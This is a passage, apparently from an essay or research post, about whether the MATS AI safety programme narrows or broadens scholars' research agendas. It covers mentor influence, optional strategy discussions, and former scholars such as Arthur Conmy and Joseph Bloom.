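One compromise would be to test only the biggest agendas. Fifty people working on one agenda should be able to show that it beats a simple baseline, while a three-person agenda could continue because of its exploration value. MATS already does something a little like this with candidates rated between 5 and 7, since it can accept someone to keep its portfolio varied even if their rating alone wouldn't justify it.

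### Teaching scholars about rival agendas

MATS could also make scholars less dependent on their mentors without changing the mentors. It has long told scholars to "download but don't defer", which means learning how their mentor thinks without simply adopting the mentor's conclusions. It invites speakers who disagree with each other, and several scholars have changed mentors when their interests changed.

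Applying can also broaden people's interests. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes interviewing with 12 of the 40 available mentors and learning about various research areas in the process. The applicant says 12 interviews was unusually many.

Courses have worked less well. In summer 2023, MATS offered four discussions based on a general course in AI alignment. Only about 15% of scholars went to all four, and about 25% went to none. Some mentors had told their scholars to give the course low priority. On average, scholars still said they understood the major agendas better by the end of the programme, but one wrote that MATS had made them concentrate on a few areas, so their general knowledge had plausibly got worse.

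The next round had seven weekly discussions about AI safety strategy instead. About half the scholars wanted fewer, and MATS decided to make them opt-in. The scholars' preference was understandable, since they had ten weeks to produce research and often needed a publication to get a job. But those who would learn most from hearing about other agendas may be the least likely to sign up.

### Do former scholars spread agendas or reproduce them?

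Recruiting former scholars as mentors is an obvious way to make a field less dependent on a few senior people, but it may not make the research more varied, since new mentors may teach what they were taught.

Arthur Conmy is the clearest documented case of an agenda being passed on. He went from MATS to Nanda's team and was soon supervising SAE projects. Newcomers gained another supervisor, but he was on the same team and worked on the same agenda.

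Joseph Bloom is a more mixed example. He kept working on SAEs after his time in Nanda's stream, but he also joined the next group of scholars in writing the paper on canonical units, which criticized SAEs.

Other former scholars have changed fields. Peter Barnett worked on an empirical version of agent foundations at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. He and another former scholar, Lisa Thiergart, then began to explore technical governance. Neither was in Nanda's stream, and the institute itself was moving towards governance at the time, so their employer may have influenced them more than MATS did.

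These cases are too few to show which outcome is more common. A list of every former scholar who has become a mentor, comparing their agenda with their own mentor's, would help. Nobody seems to have done this, although MATS has most of the records.

Former scholars also have some influence without being mentors. In summer 2023, seven of them helped grade the research plans that scholars had to submit halfway through the programme, and MATS used the grades to help decide who could stay for the extension. If those graders had mostly come from one or two streams, their taste could have affected scholars who had never met the graders' mentors.
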